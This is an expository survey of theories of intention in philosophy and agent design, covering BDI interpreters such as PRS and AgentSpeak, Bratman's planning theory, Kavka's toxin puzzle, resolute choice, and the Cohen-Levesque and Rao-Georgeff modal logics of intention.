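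The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Agre and Chapman accepted that Pengi might need a plan if the game became harder. Ginsberg thought that fast, unreflective responses were suitable for video games and walking, and that designers could prepare agents for likely contingencies. They still disagreed about how often an agent must stop and reason. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) gave plans a different function, which was to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do.

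### A library of recipes and a stack of intentions

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), designed by Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky in the 1980s, is a compromise between planning and improvising. Its designers write recipes in advance, and the agent selects among them as events occur. The BDI language AgentSpeak(L) is based on PRS. Each entry in an agent's plan library has a trigger, a context in which it applies, and a body containing actions or further goals. A household robot might have three entries:

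| Entry | Trigger | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New goal: get bread | The shop is open | Reach the shop, then buy bread |
| 2 | New goal: reach the shop | It is dry | Cycle there |
| 3 | New goal: reach the shop | It is raining | Take an umbrella, then walk there |

Suppose the robot receives the goal of getting bread, and believes that the shop is open and that it is raining. One cycle of the interpreter, the program that runs the agent, goes as follows:

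1. It takes the new goal from a queue of events.
2. It finds the entries with a matching trigger and checks their contexts against the robot's beliefs. Only entry 1 qualifies.
3. It places entry 1 on a new stack. This stack is the robot's intention.
4. It carries out the next step on the stack. This step is itself a goal, reaching the shop, so the interpreter adds it to the queue.
5. It collects any new events from outside and removes intentions that the robot has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

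In the next cycle, the interpreter selects entry 3, places it on top of entry 1, and has the robot take an umbrella. The stack now contains "walk to the shop" above "buy bread". When the robot arrives, the interpreter removes the finished entry and continues with the one below. If the rain stops on the way, the robot keeps walking, because the interpreter checked the weather only when it selected the entry.

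Agre and Chapman remarked that most "reactive planning" systems resembled the executing half of a planner, with a library written by someone else. This is fair, since nothing in the cycle works out a new recipe. If a flood blocks the road and no plan in the library deals with floods, the robot cannot invent a detour. But a library is easy to extend. Rao and Georgeff report in *BDI Agents* that changing the tactics in an air-combat simulation took two months when the tactics were written as FORTRAN rules, and less than a day after library plans replaced the rules.

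### How well the program matches the theory

Rao and Georgeff present their interpreter as an application of a theory in which beliefs, desires and intentions are relations between possible worlds. They acknowledge that an agent built exactly to the theory would have to do uncomputable reasoning, so the practical version stores only simple facts about the present. The robot can store the belief that the shop is open, but not the belief that either the shop or the bakery is open.

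Rao (1996) observed that working systems treated the three attitudes as data structures rather than as the theory's modal operators. In response, he gave AgentSpeak(L) a formal semantics based on how its programs run. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* builds on Rao's account and identifies some omissions in it, to help narrow the remaining gap between formal models and working systems.

The stack can also be compared with Pollack's definition, since it represents what the robot intends to do. The order of its entries shows what each action is for, such as walking to the shop to buy bread. A wet umbrella is not on the stack, so the robot does not intend it. However, the library entries don't list effects, so the robot can't foresee that its umbrella will get wet. STRIPS does represent effects, but it doesn't mark which ones are intended.

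The robot also has no separate belief that its recipe will work. Rao and Georgeff call library plans a special form of belief, but the basic interpreter has no step for re-examining them. If the shop stops selling bread, entry 1 will fail, and the robot will select it again the next day unless a designer has provided for this case. Pollack, by contrast, can identify the false belief behind her plan when she learns that Kathy has gone home, and call Kathy's house instead.

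### Adding a language model

A language model could write new recipes when none in the library fit, and supply some of the everyday knowledge that directions leave out. So far, Zuppiroli and colleagues have tested more limited uses of their ontology of beliefs, desires and intentions. In one set of experiments, they give language models the ontology along with MS-LaTTE, a dataset of everyday tasks, and examine whether the ontology helps the models detect contradictions, describe mental states coherently, and answer questions such as which goal a plan serves. In the other set, an agent program converts statements stored as web data into beliefs, reasons with them, and converts the results back into web data.

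The ontology distinguishes an intention from the ordered list of tasks it specifies, which avoids an old confusion about plans. But a language model's statement that an agent intends to buy bread is only a description until something like the interpreter acts on it. Zuppiroli and colleagues use separate experiments to study how such descriptions are written and how a running agent uses them.

If a language model wrote recipes for the library, a designer would need to check for both errors in Pollack's mail example. A program can easily detect steps the agent cannot perform by comparing them with a list of its actions. Checking whether the remaining steps would achieve the goal requires predicting their effects, which raises the frame and qualification problems again.

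## Whether intentions are more than beliefs and preferences

Pollack's definition of having a plan lists intentions separately from beliefs, and the robot that fetches bread keeps its intentions on a separate stack. Decision theory uses only probabilities and utilities. When Nora leaves for the shop at five, the theory can explain her trip by her liking for bread and her confidence that the shop is open, but it has no term for her decision at noon to go. If a designer could do without such a term, there would be one fewer kind of state to build.

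According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that to give the intention with which someone acts is only to redescribe the action in terms of a desire and a belief. On this account, Nora walks to the shop with the intention of getting bread if she wants bread and believes that walking there is a way to get it. By 1978 Davidson had seen a gap in the account. Someone may intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and then there is no action to redescribe. Most philosophers of action now accept that intending is a state of mind, but they disagree about whether it is a separate state or some arrangement of beliefs and desires.

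### Bratman's planning theory

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intention is a separate state, because people use intentions for things that ordinary beliefs and desires cannot do. Meyer and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow. Because she intends to go, she has to decide how to get there. Once she decides to drive, she no longer needs train timetables. She should also turn down an invitation that would keep her at home. When the time comes, she goes, unless she has reconsidered. If she only wanted to give the lecture, that desire would be one of many influences on what she did tomorrow, and she would have no reason yet to plan the journey.

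Intentions can serve these purposes only if they fit together, so Bratman holds them to stricter standards than desires. Let B be the set of worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs, and let I₁, …, Iₙ be the propositions she intends to make true. His two standards of consistency are then roughly:

- Weak consistency: at least one world belongs to all of I₁, …, Iₙ.
- Strong consistency: at least one world belongs to all of I₁, …, Iₙ and to B.

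Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but intending both would be irrational. Bratman's 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, adds two more requirements. An agent who intends an end and believes some means is necessary for it must also intend the means, which is called means-end coherence, and intentions should resist reconsideration.

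According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends these norms on practical grounds, arguing that agents who follow them get more of what they want in the long run. They can decide in advance what to do when they won't be able to think clearly, carry out projects that take months, and coordinate with other people.

### Two linked video games

Bratman uses a series of video game examples to argue against what he calls the Simple View, that whoever does something intentionally also intends to do it.

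A player guides a missile towards a target on a screen. The game is hard and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He has hit it intentionally. Next, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits only the first target, still intentionally. Finally, someone links the games so that the machines shut down if both missiles are about to hit, which makes it impossible to hit both targets. He knows this, and there is a reward for hitting either target.

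Playing both games can still be sensible. Suppose each missile has an independent 0.3 chance of being on course. If he plays one game, he wins with probability 0.3. If he plays both, he wins when exactly one missile is on course, which has probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Suppose he hits target 1. On the Simple View, he must have intended to hit it. He was trying just as hard to hit target 2, for the same reasons, so he must have intended that too. But he knows he cannot hit both, so having both intentions would violate strong consistency and make him irrational. He is not irrational, so Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither. He may have intended only to try for each target, and he can try for both.

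A defender of the Simple View could reply that the player intentionally hits only "one of the two targets", which he can consistently intend. Bratman answers that the player guides each attempt separately. He steers the first missile by watching target 1, and stops because he sees that he has hit it. The case would be different if he had fired a single shot at two targets close together. The defender could also reply that the reward gives the player good reason to have inconsistent intentions. But he can pursue the reward just as well by trying for each target without intending to hit it.

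Hugh McCann objects that Bratman now has too many states resembling intentions, since the player "endeavours" to hit each target without intending to. One could instead say that the player does intend to hit both, and that good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency. This requires fewer concepts, but an agent must still distinguish the aims it can build further plans on from those it is merely pursuing. Someone might sensibly apply for jobs in two distant cities, but would be foolish to rent a flat in each. If a program required all its aims to be jointly achievable, it would never apply for the second job, but without that requirement it might rent both flats.

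### Attempts to reduce intention

On the simplest reduction, to intend an action is to have a desire that guides one towards it and a belief that one will do it. Wayne Davis pointed out that the desire and the belief might be unconnected. Nora may want to wake early and believe that she will, but only because there are builders next door. Davis therefore required the belief to rest on the desire. The belief then contributes nothing to the action, because it is only a prediction of what the desire will bring about. Neil Sinhababu and others still defend reductions to desire and belief. They have to explain how a desire can settle what a person will do, since even her strongest desire may leave her undecided.

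Davidson's later proposal identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman tested this on ties, such as when Nora finds cycling and taking the bus equally good. If intending to cycle means judging it better than every alternative, she cannot intend either. If it means judging it no worse than any alternative, she can intend both, although she can't do both. People may also decide against their own judgement, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to carry on. Davidson replied that the smoker judges quitting better given all the considerations he has in mind, but unconditionally judges smoking better. Few philosophers have found this convincing, because people seem able to act against unconditional judgements too.

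Other philosophers treat intention as a kind of belief. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "I intend to go, but I may not go", and why intentions, like beliefs, should be consistent. David Velleman describes intentions as self-fulfilling expectations: people want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect to do. Bratman objects that the same desire should then motivate people to trip when they expect to trip. Kieran Setiya, following Harman, limits intentions to beliefs that can guide and motivate action through practical thought, which excludes the belief that one will trip.

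The main difficulty for this approach is that people intend things they do not believe they will do. Bratman's example is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home, but knows that he goes into "automatic pilot" when riding and may well forget. Setiya suggests that forming an intention need only make someone more confident that he will act than he would otherwise have been. But a theory that requires only a weaker belief can lose its explanation of why intentions should be consistent. Suppose intending to do something required only believing that one will probably do it. If Nora were 60 per cent confident of doing each of two independent errands, she would be only 36 per cent confident of doing both. She could then rationally intend each errand but could not intend to do both. Bratman thinks it should always be possible to combine rational intentions into a larger plan.

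Ties also show how much decision theory leaves out. Two copies of Nora could have the same utilities and the same beliefs about everything outside their control, yet one has decided to cycle and is looking for her bicycle lamp, while the other has decided to take the bus and is looking for change. Their preferences cannot explain the difference, but their beliefs about what they are going to do could, so the reduction of intention to belief is the most promising. However, each copy formed her belief by deciding, without first having evidence that it was true. Paul Grice called this "licensed wishful thinking". Setiya replies that knowing how to do something can entitle a person to believe that she will do it. If he is right, intentions are beliefs with their own rules, and a designer would have to store and revise them separately from other beliefs.

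### Whether a decision creates a reason

A decision might instead affect later reasoning by adding a reason to act. Suppose that taking the bus is worth 6 to Nora and cycling is worth 5, but she decides to cycle. If the decision counts as a reason worth 2, cycling is now worth 7 and becomes the right choice. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Bratman rejected it because a bad decision should not justify itself. He also thought that treating intentions as reasons made them too weak. Reasons can be outweighed, but someone who intends an end and refuses to intend the necessary means has made a mistake whatever other reasons they have. His argument still allows a decision to add a reason when the action would have been rational anyway, as in a tie.

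Bratman's practical defence of the norms has a similar problem. Suppose a habit of sticking to decisions benefits Nora overall, but not today. If the value of the habit gives her a reason to cycle today, the bootstrapping problem returns. If it does not, she has good reason to keep a habit that makes her act irrationally.

He later adopted a suggestion by John Broome, that the norm forbids only a combination:

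intending E, believing that M is necessary for E, and not intending M.

Someone who intends to rob a bank and believes that this requires stealing a car is under no pressure to steal one, because they could also satisfy the norm by giving up the robbery. This removes the bootstrapping, but it justifies only coherence at a given moment. Nora could satisfy the norm by dropping her ends whenever the means became tiresome. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and regard such norms as a myth. They hold that there are only reasons for acting in one way or another. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum also wants to return the main role in practical rationality to actions.

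### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) devised a case in which intending and acting have different consequences. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention. She keeps the money even if she doesn't drink the toxin. The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

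In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person will receive a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make her ill for a day. She would happily be ill for a day for that much money. But she knows that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she does not intend to drink, and muttering "I will drink that toxin" does not give her the intention either. Kavka concludes that people cannot command themselves to intend something at will, because intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, not on reasons for having the intention. He compares this with belief, which nobody can adopt for a reward without evidence.

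Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, shows that this explanation needs refining. People sometimes form intentions for the sake of having them, for example by making a decision now so that they can concentrate on something else. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined Ted, whom a curse forces to drink any toxin he comes across. Ted can choose only whether to drink it intentionally, and his intentions persist unless he finds a reason to revoke them. He can therefore win the million, although nothing will justify his drinking. Mele thinks most people cannot do the same because they are certain they will not even try to drink, while Ted is not. Rudy-Hiller thinks they are certain because they expect to have no motive that could explain their drinking intentionally, whereas Ted's persisting intention gives him one.

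David Gauthier thought that an ordinary person could rationally intend to drink the toxin, and should then drink it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he defends the underlying idea with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better by harvesting together than alone. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning help he has already received. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. If the farmer always does what will be best from that point on, he knows that he will not return the help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

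Gauthier's solution is to evaluate whole courses of action. The farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he cannot choose that course, because choosing to give the assurance includes intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give it and keep it. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes the resulting test, that keeping a commitment is rational if the agent expects to do better by it than if he had made no commitment. Drinking the toxin passes, since a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither.

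Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that a rational intention makes the intended action rational. The objection has some force once the agent has the money but has not yet drunk the toxin. Gauthier answers that anyone who would reason their way out of drinking it would not have got the money.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

The same disagreement appears in the theory of choice over time. In the 1970s the economist Peter Hammond compared naive and sophisticated ways of choosing when preferences change, and the philosopher Edward McClennen later defended a third, which he called resolute choice. Their differences show up in a small decision tree. At six o'clock Nora can stay at home or go to a party. If she goes, she can leave at ten or stay until two. Her preferences will change during the evening:

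| Outcome | Value to Nora at six | Value to Nora at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 4 |
| Go and leave at ten | 10 | 6 |
| Go and stay until two | 1 | 8 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether she will follow it. For example, she goes to the party planning to leave at ten. At ten, she values staying at 8 and leaving at 6, so she stays, which is the worst outcome according to her preferences at six o'clock.

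A sophisticated chooser starts from the end of the tree. She predicts that at ten she would stay out, so at six she chooses to stay at home, worth 4, over a late night, worth 1.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it. She goes, leaves at ten although by then she would rather stay, and gets the outcome worth 10.

In the toxin case, sophisticated choosers predict that they will not drink, so they cannot form the intention to drink, and they receive nothing. Resolute choosers intend to drink, receive the million and spend a day in pain. McClennen and Gauthier both thought a rational person could do this. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both of them.

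Bratman wanted to allow Nora to leave the party without having to recommend drinking the toxin. As Holton (2009) explains in *Strength of Will*, Bratman accepts a linking principle, that nobody should form an intention she expects she should rationally abandon when the time comes. He adds that an agent has good reason to stick to a plan, despite a change in her preferences, if at the end she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having given it up. Suppose that on the morning after the party, Nora sees things as she did at six. She would be glad to have left at ten and would regret having stayed, so she should leave. Someone who has drunk the toxin will not be glad she did, because she would have had the money anyway. She should therefore not drink it, and by the linking principle she cannot rationally intend to. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds this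 appeal to regret a particularly compelling solution. However, it gives Gauthier's farmer no reason to stick to his plan, because once he is in Florida he will not be glad that he spent a week on someone else's crops.

The philosopher Richard Holton objects that it can be rational to persist even when the condition fails. His example is Yuri, who vows undying love to Tonia or Lara, whichever he is with. All three agree that he should commit to one of the women. But if Yuri is contented by nature, he will regret neither choice, and if he is discontented, he will regret both.

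Holton relies instead on the difference between reconsidering an intention and leaving it alone. It is irrational to reopen a question, conclude that one should change course, and then not do so, but it may be rational not to reopen the question at all, even if doing so would change one's mind. For example, suppose a ship's officer has instruments that show an attack coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. She could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. But she expects more attacks, so she decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment and turns her attention elsewhere. If she reconsidered, she might find the position and save missiles, but she is right not to reconsider.

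Holton suggests that someone could rationally drink the toxin in the same way. People may be unable to form the intention, but that would be because of how they are made. He asks how parents would bring up children in a world full of such offers, and points out that parents already teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise.

### What an unlimited reasoner would still need

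Holton's defence works best when reconsidering takes an agent considerable effort. An agent that could instantly work out the consequences of every option would save no effort by leaving a question closed.

Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, describe what it would mean for such an agent to intend something. Their example is Phil, an American politician who is sure of keeping his seat in the House of Representatives, which is worth 200 to him. He could instead run for the Senate, where winning is worth 300 and losing 100. He could also retire, but does not seriously consider it. Each world he believes possible is a tree of choices. The trees represent his goals once retirement is removed, and his intentions once only the best branches remain. Without an opinion poll, he should run for the Senate if his chance of winning, p, is above one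 half, since 300p + 100(1 − p) is then more than 200.

For an unlimited reasoner like Phil, an intention is only a record of the calculation behind it. If his preferences are complete and stable, and nobody else's behaviour depends on what he intends, he can throw the record away, because repeating the calculation later will give him the same plan or one just as good. Intentions save effort by raising questions and ruling out options, but an unlimited reasoner doesn't need to save effort.

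Phil would still need some record if his preferences had gaps. Without one, he could lose money on trades like those with the egg and the album, however well he calculated. He could avoid this by remembering the options he had refused, as Thornley's policy requires, or by committing himself to keeping whatever he first chose. If an agent's preferences shifted predictably, as Nora's do at the party, perfect foresight would only make it a sophisticated chooser, which in Nora's situation would stay at home.

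People also need lasting decisions to coordinate with each other. Suppose two friends want to meet, and the station and the bridge would suit them equally well. Each should go wherever the other goes, but calculation can't determine which place that is. If one of them announces that she is going to the station, the other can rely on it as long as the decision will last. She only needs to have decided, because once her friend is on the way, she has no reason to go anywhere else.

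Gauthier's farmer needs more than this, because he must keep an intention even though he would gain by dropping it. Better reasoning does not help him, because the more accurately both farmers can predict his choice, the more certain it is that he will harvest alone. A machine whose program others can inspect would be in much the same position, since it could not fake an assurance. Its designer could make it trustworthy with a rule against reopening certain decisions, but if the rule covered every decision made for the sake of a reward, the machine would also drink the toxin.

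## Intention in modal logic

A designer who wants a machine to treat some decisions as settled has to state exactly what having and keeping an intention involves. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave the standard logical account in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), which defines intention in terms of belief, choice, time and action. They took their requirements from Bratman, although he denied that intention can be reduced to other attitudes. Rao and Georgeff soon proposed a rival logic that treats intention as being as basic as belief. Both logics build on the possible-worlds definition, where having an attitude to p means that p is true in every world in some set. Applied to intention, this definition wrongly implies that people intend everything that is true in the worlds they aim for.

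### From chosen worlds to intention

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a world is a time line, a single sequence of events. BEL p holds when p is true on every time line compatible with the agent's beliefs, and GOAL p holds when p is true on every time line compatible with her choices. Suppose Nora thinks that this afternoon she might walk to the shop and get bread, walk there and find the bread sold out, or stay at home. If she chooses the first future and p is "Nora will have bread later", GOAL p holds but BEL p does not, because she gets no bread in the other two.

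The chosen time lines must be among those the agent believes possible, a condition called realism. As a result, BEL p implies GOAL p. If Nora is certain that the sun will set this evening, she also has that as a "goal". GOAL p therefore means only that p holds in the futures she has chosen, and a real aim has to meet further conditions. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) sets out Cohen and Levesque's definitions in full.

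An achievement goal is something the agent believes is false now and has chosen to be true later:

A-GOAL p = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL ¬p

LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. A persistent goal adds commitment:

P-GOAL p = A-GOAL p ∧ BEFORE(BEL p ∨ BEL(never p), ¬GOAL(LATER p))

BEFORE(q, r) means that r comes true only if q has come true by then. The agent therefore keeps the goal at least until she believes that she has achieved it or that it will never come about. This condition concerns what she does later, so whether Nora has a persistent goal at noon may depend on what she does at three. As Creel notes, agents can be mistaken about their own commitments.

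An intention to perform an action a is a particular kind of persistent goal:

INTEND₁ a = P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS a)?; a))

The question mark marks a test that the preceding condition holds at that moment, and the semicolon means "followed by". The agent is committed to having done action a immediately after believing that she was about to do it. Without the test, Nora could fulfil an intention to ring her neighbour's bell by tripping and falling against it.

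People also intend results without knowing exactly how they will bring them about, which takes a longer definition:

INTEND₂ p = P-GOAL ∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′(HAPPENS e′; p?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬(HAPPENS e; p?)]?; e; p?)

The agent is committed to having brought about p by some sequence of actions e. Just before starting, she must believe that she is about to do something, e′, that ends with p being true. She need not know that it will be e, but her choices must not have ruled out e leading to p.

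Creel points out that the logic represents the order of actions and results in time, but not causal links between them. This makes the reference to the agent's actions less useful than it looks. For example, if Nora is certain all afternoon that she will read until dark, she seems to meet the definition of intending that it be dark.

Meyer and colleagues describe how David Sadek and Philippe Bretier amended the definition of intention to cover cases where the agent's action leads someone else to achieve the goal, as when Nora asks her neighbour to buy the bread. Sadek and Bretier also considered a stronger definition that commits the agent to every means she believes would work. Critics objected that someone who intends to visit Paris would then be committed to stealing a car if the trains were on strike.

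In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin simplify the logic and give a complete set of axioms for it. They also argue that an achievement goal should be to *believe* that p is true, since otherwise the agent may never know when to stop. On this definition, a general who is sure he will never find out whether his message arrived cannot have its arrival as an achievement goal. The definition would make goals easier for a program to manage, but it excludes some ordinary aims. For example, a woman writing her will can aim for her granddaughter to have the house, although she herself will not be alive to see it.

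### Little Nell

McDermott posed the "Little Nell" problem in 1982. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track. Dudley learns of this in time and intends to save her. He is confident, so he believes she will be saved. When he reviews his plans, he sees no point in intending something that will happen anyway. He drops the intention, and the train kills Nell.

Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal prevents this. Dudley may drop the goal if he believes that Nell is already safe or never will be, but believing that she *will* be safe is not enough. In *The Little Nell Problem*, Thomason (2016) objects that this definition makes agents too stubborn. Suppose Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend, and then a friend says she will bring some. Alex should drop his intention, even though he doesn't have the beer yet and can still get it.

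Thomason writes that the theory lets an agent drop an intention in only two ways. But Cohen and Levesque also have a version that ties a persistent goal to a reason and lets the agent drop the goal when the reason no longer holds. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this version with a student who has forgotten her key and plans to climb the dormitory wall. When someone else opens the door, she can abandon the climb, although she has not done it and still could. Alex could likewise drop his intention if his reason was that he would otherwise have no beer. But the definition does not explain how an agent recognises what will otherwise happen, as Dudley must do to see that Nell will die if he does not act.

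Andrew Haas proposes that Dudley's reason is that Nell *might* die, which remains true after he has made his plan. Thomason replies that this would give people too many reasons. A share price might rise or fall, so an investor would have a reason to buy and a reason to sell. Alex would also have to keep his intention because his friend might forget.

Thomason's own rule uses a conditional. An agent should drop an intention if it believes that the goal would come about even if it did not act on any plan to achieve it. The condition covers every such plan, not just the chosen one, because Dudley may have two good routes to the track. Nell would still be saved if he abandoned his chosen route and took the other, but this is no reason to give up both. To apply the rule, Dudley can consider what he would otherwise do this morning, such as cook breakfast and read a novel, and predict whether Nell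 would survive. Thomason argues that this is no harder than ordinary planning.

The rule breaks down if Dudley and his colleague Dick each promise to save Nell if the other does not. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes. If each foresees this, both go, but if each foresees that the other will go, both stay home again. Thomason thinks common sense gives no answer here either. But someone still has to go, and Dudley could settle the matter by refusing to reconsider his original intention.

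### Singh's counterexamples

Munindar Singh raised several objections to Cohen and Levesque's logic. One concerns a theorem about persistent goals. If an agent has a persistent goal p, is never wrong when she believes p, and will not come to believe that p is impossible before she drops the goal, then p will eventually be true. In Singh's example, which Creel quotes, an agent has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If the conditions hold, Kohl will get there even if nobody tries to bring it about.

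The proof assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever. The agent must therefore eventually drop the goal, and she may do so only if she believes that she has achieved it or that it is impossible. The theorem's conditions rule out her believing that it is impossible, so she must come to believe that Kohl is on the summit. Since she is never wrong when she believes this, he is there.

Creel's thesis replaces this assumption with more limited ones. In an article with the same title, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) add an assumption against endless procrastination. An agent who keeps a persistent goal, and doesn't come to think it impossible, must eventually form a plan she is sure will work and begin to carry it out. This brings action back into the theory, but the new assumption is still implausible, because someone can want Kohl on Everest for the rest of her life without thinking of a way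 to get him there.

Singh also noticed that an agent cannot intend to repeat what she has just done. Suppose a farmer has just planted alfalfa and wants to plant it again. To intend this, he needs a persistent goal of having planted alfalfa, which requires him to believe that he hasn't just done so. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their outcomes, and that these outcomes differ. A lumberjack's second stroke, for example, is meant to make a deeper cut than the first.

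The definitions also require agents to know their actions too far in advance. Suppose Nora intends to walk to the shop and buy bread, and also to post a letter, but doesn't know which she will finish first. If she stops on the way to post the letter, she has not carried out the sequence of actions she believed she was about to perform. Under these definitions, she has therefore not fulfilled her first intention, even if she comes home with bread. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish weak intentions, which need no complete plan, from strong ones, where the agent believes she is about to carry out a plan that will succeed. Nora can hold both intentions weakly and fit their steps together as she goes.

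*Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (Singh, 1991) challenges Cohen and Levesque's idea of commitment. In one example, Joe intends to go to Mars so that the history books will mention him, but then realises that he does not want to go through the training. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition he must persist, because he still wants to be famous and going to Mars is neither done nor impossible. They could let agents drop an intention whenever it no longer seems worth the effort, but Singh argues that this would leave the concept empty. Agents would only have to intend whatever is worth intending at the moment, and an agent who checks that continually has no use for intentions. Singh instead proposes fixing in advance how much effort an intention is worth, and reconsidering it only after spending that much.

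### Trees of options

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) replaces time lines with trees. Each tree has one past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Several trees, each a possible world, represent the agent's uncertainty about the state of the world. The branches at a decision point in a decision tree correspond to branches within one possible world, while the branches at a chance point correspond to different possible worlds.

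Trees let us separate what can happen from what must happen. A statement about the future is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch from the present moment and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. If Nora could go to the shop or stay at home, getting bread might be optional but not inevitable.

Rao and Georgeff's logic has three basic operators, BEL, GOAL and INTEND, each with its own set of accessible trees. An agent intends p if p is true in every intention tree. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, and every goal tree must contain an intention tree. One tree contains another if cutting branches from the first, and changing nothing else, produces the second. Nora's belief tree might have branches for going to the shop, going to the bakery and staying at home. If she wants bread, her goal tree leaves out staying at home, and if she decides on the shop, her intention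 tree leaves out the bakery as well.

Rao and Georgeff then add axioms. If an agent intends a simple action now, she does it:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

"Does" covers failed attempts as well as successful ones, because a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails still changes the world, unlike one who never tries. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom rather strict, since an agent might sensibly put the action off. Another axiom requires an agent to give up every intention eventually, whether or not she has fulfilled it. Separate axioms determine when she may do so, so a designer can change an agent's commitment policy without changing the definition of intention.

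This logic also avoids Dudley's problem. He may believe that he will save Nell if he acts as he intends, but his belief trees still contain branches where he cooks breakfast and she dies. Her rescue is therefore optional rather than inevitable, and his confidence does not make the intention seem unnecessary.

### What an agent must believe about what it intends

Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at a bookshop but suspects he will forget and ride past. A logic of intention should allow this, but it should not let him intend to stop while believing that he won't. Philosophers call these two requirements together the asymmetry thesis.

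Cohen and Levesque's basic logic follows the rule. The chosen time lines may be only some of those the cyclist believes possible, so he can stop on all the chosen ones and ride past on others. If he believed he would never stop, he would ride past on every time line he believed possible, and so on every chosen one. Meyer and colleagues' simplified version of the definition breaks the rule, however. It requires the agent to have a persistent goal p and this belief:

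BEL(eventually, some action of mine happens and p is true after it)

They read this as a belief that the agent *can* achieve p. But this logic has no branching, so the formula means that he *will* achieve it, and the cyclist could not have the intention. Creel and colleagues' strong intentions also require a belief in success.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent who intends that p will inevitably come about must believe that p is optional. If p is true on every branch of every intention tree, then p is true on at least one branch of every belief tree, because each belief tree contains an intention tree. The cyclist therefore believes that he could stop, but not that he inevitably will. But the trees do not mark which branch will actually happen, so the logic cannot distinguish suspecting that he will forget from recognising that he might.

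The conditions relating goals to beliefs differ in strength:

| Condition | What it requires | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Realism (Cohen and Levesque) | Every chosen time line is one the agent believes possible | If she believes p, she has p as a goal |
| Strong realism (Rao and Georgeff) | Every belief tree contains a goal tree | If she has an option as a goal, she believes it is an option |
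| Weak realism (Sadek) | At least one world is both chosen and believed possible | If she has p as a goal, she does not believe p is false |

The names vary, and Meyer and colleagues also use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition.

Strong realism is too demanding for some ordinary intentions. Suppose Nora thinks the shop may already have sold out and knows of nowhere else to get bread. Then one of her belief trees has no branch where she gets bread. The goal tree and intention tree within it have no such branch either, so she cannot intend to get bread. Weak realism allows the intention as long as she has not ruled out success, because it needs only one suitable world.

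### The filling and the pain

Someone goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt. She intends the filling but not the pain. If the dentist offered an injection to prevent the pain, she would accept it. Someone who intended the pain would refuse, or look for another way to be hurt.

The possible-worlds definition makes it hard to represent a patient who intends to have a filling but does not intend the pain, for the same reason that it makes believers logically omniscient. An agent who intends whatever is true in all of a set of worlds also intends everything that follows logically from what she intends. If the set contains only worlds she believes possible, she also intends anything she believes will accompany the filling, including the pain. A theorist can defend a similar result for belief as a description of a perfect reasoner. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in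 *Hyperintensional Intention*, stress that this defence does not work for intention, because a patient who reasoned perfectly would still not intend to be hurt.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the patient has the pain as a GOAL, but not necessarily a persistent one. If she learns of the injection and stops expecting pain, she drops the pain from her goals without believing that it has happened or that it never will, so she was never committed to it. The definition also excludes consequences that are already true. For example, a patient who wants to recover from a fever cannot have an achievement goal of getting one, because she already has one.

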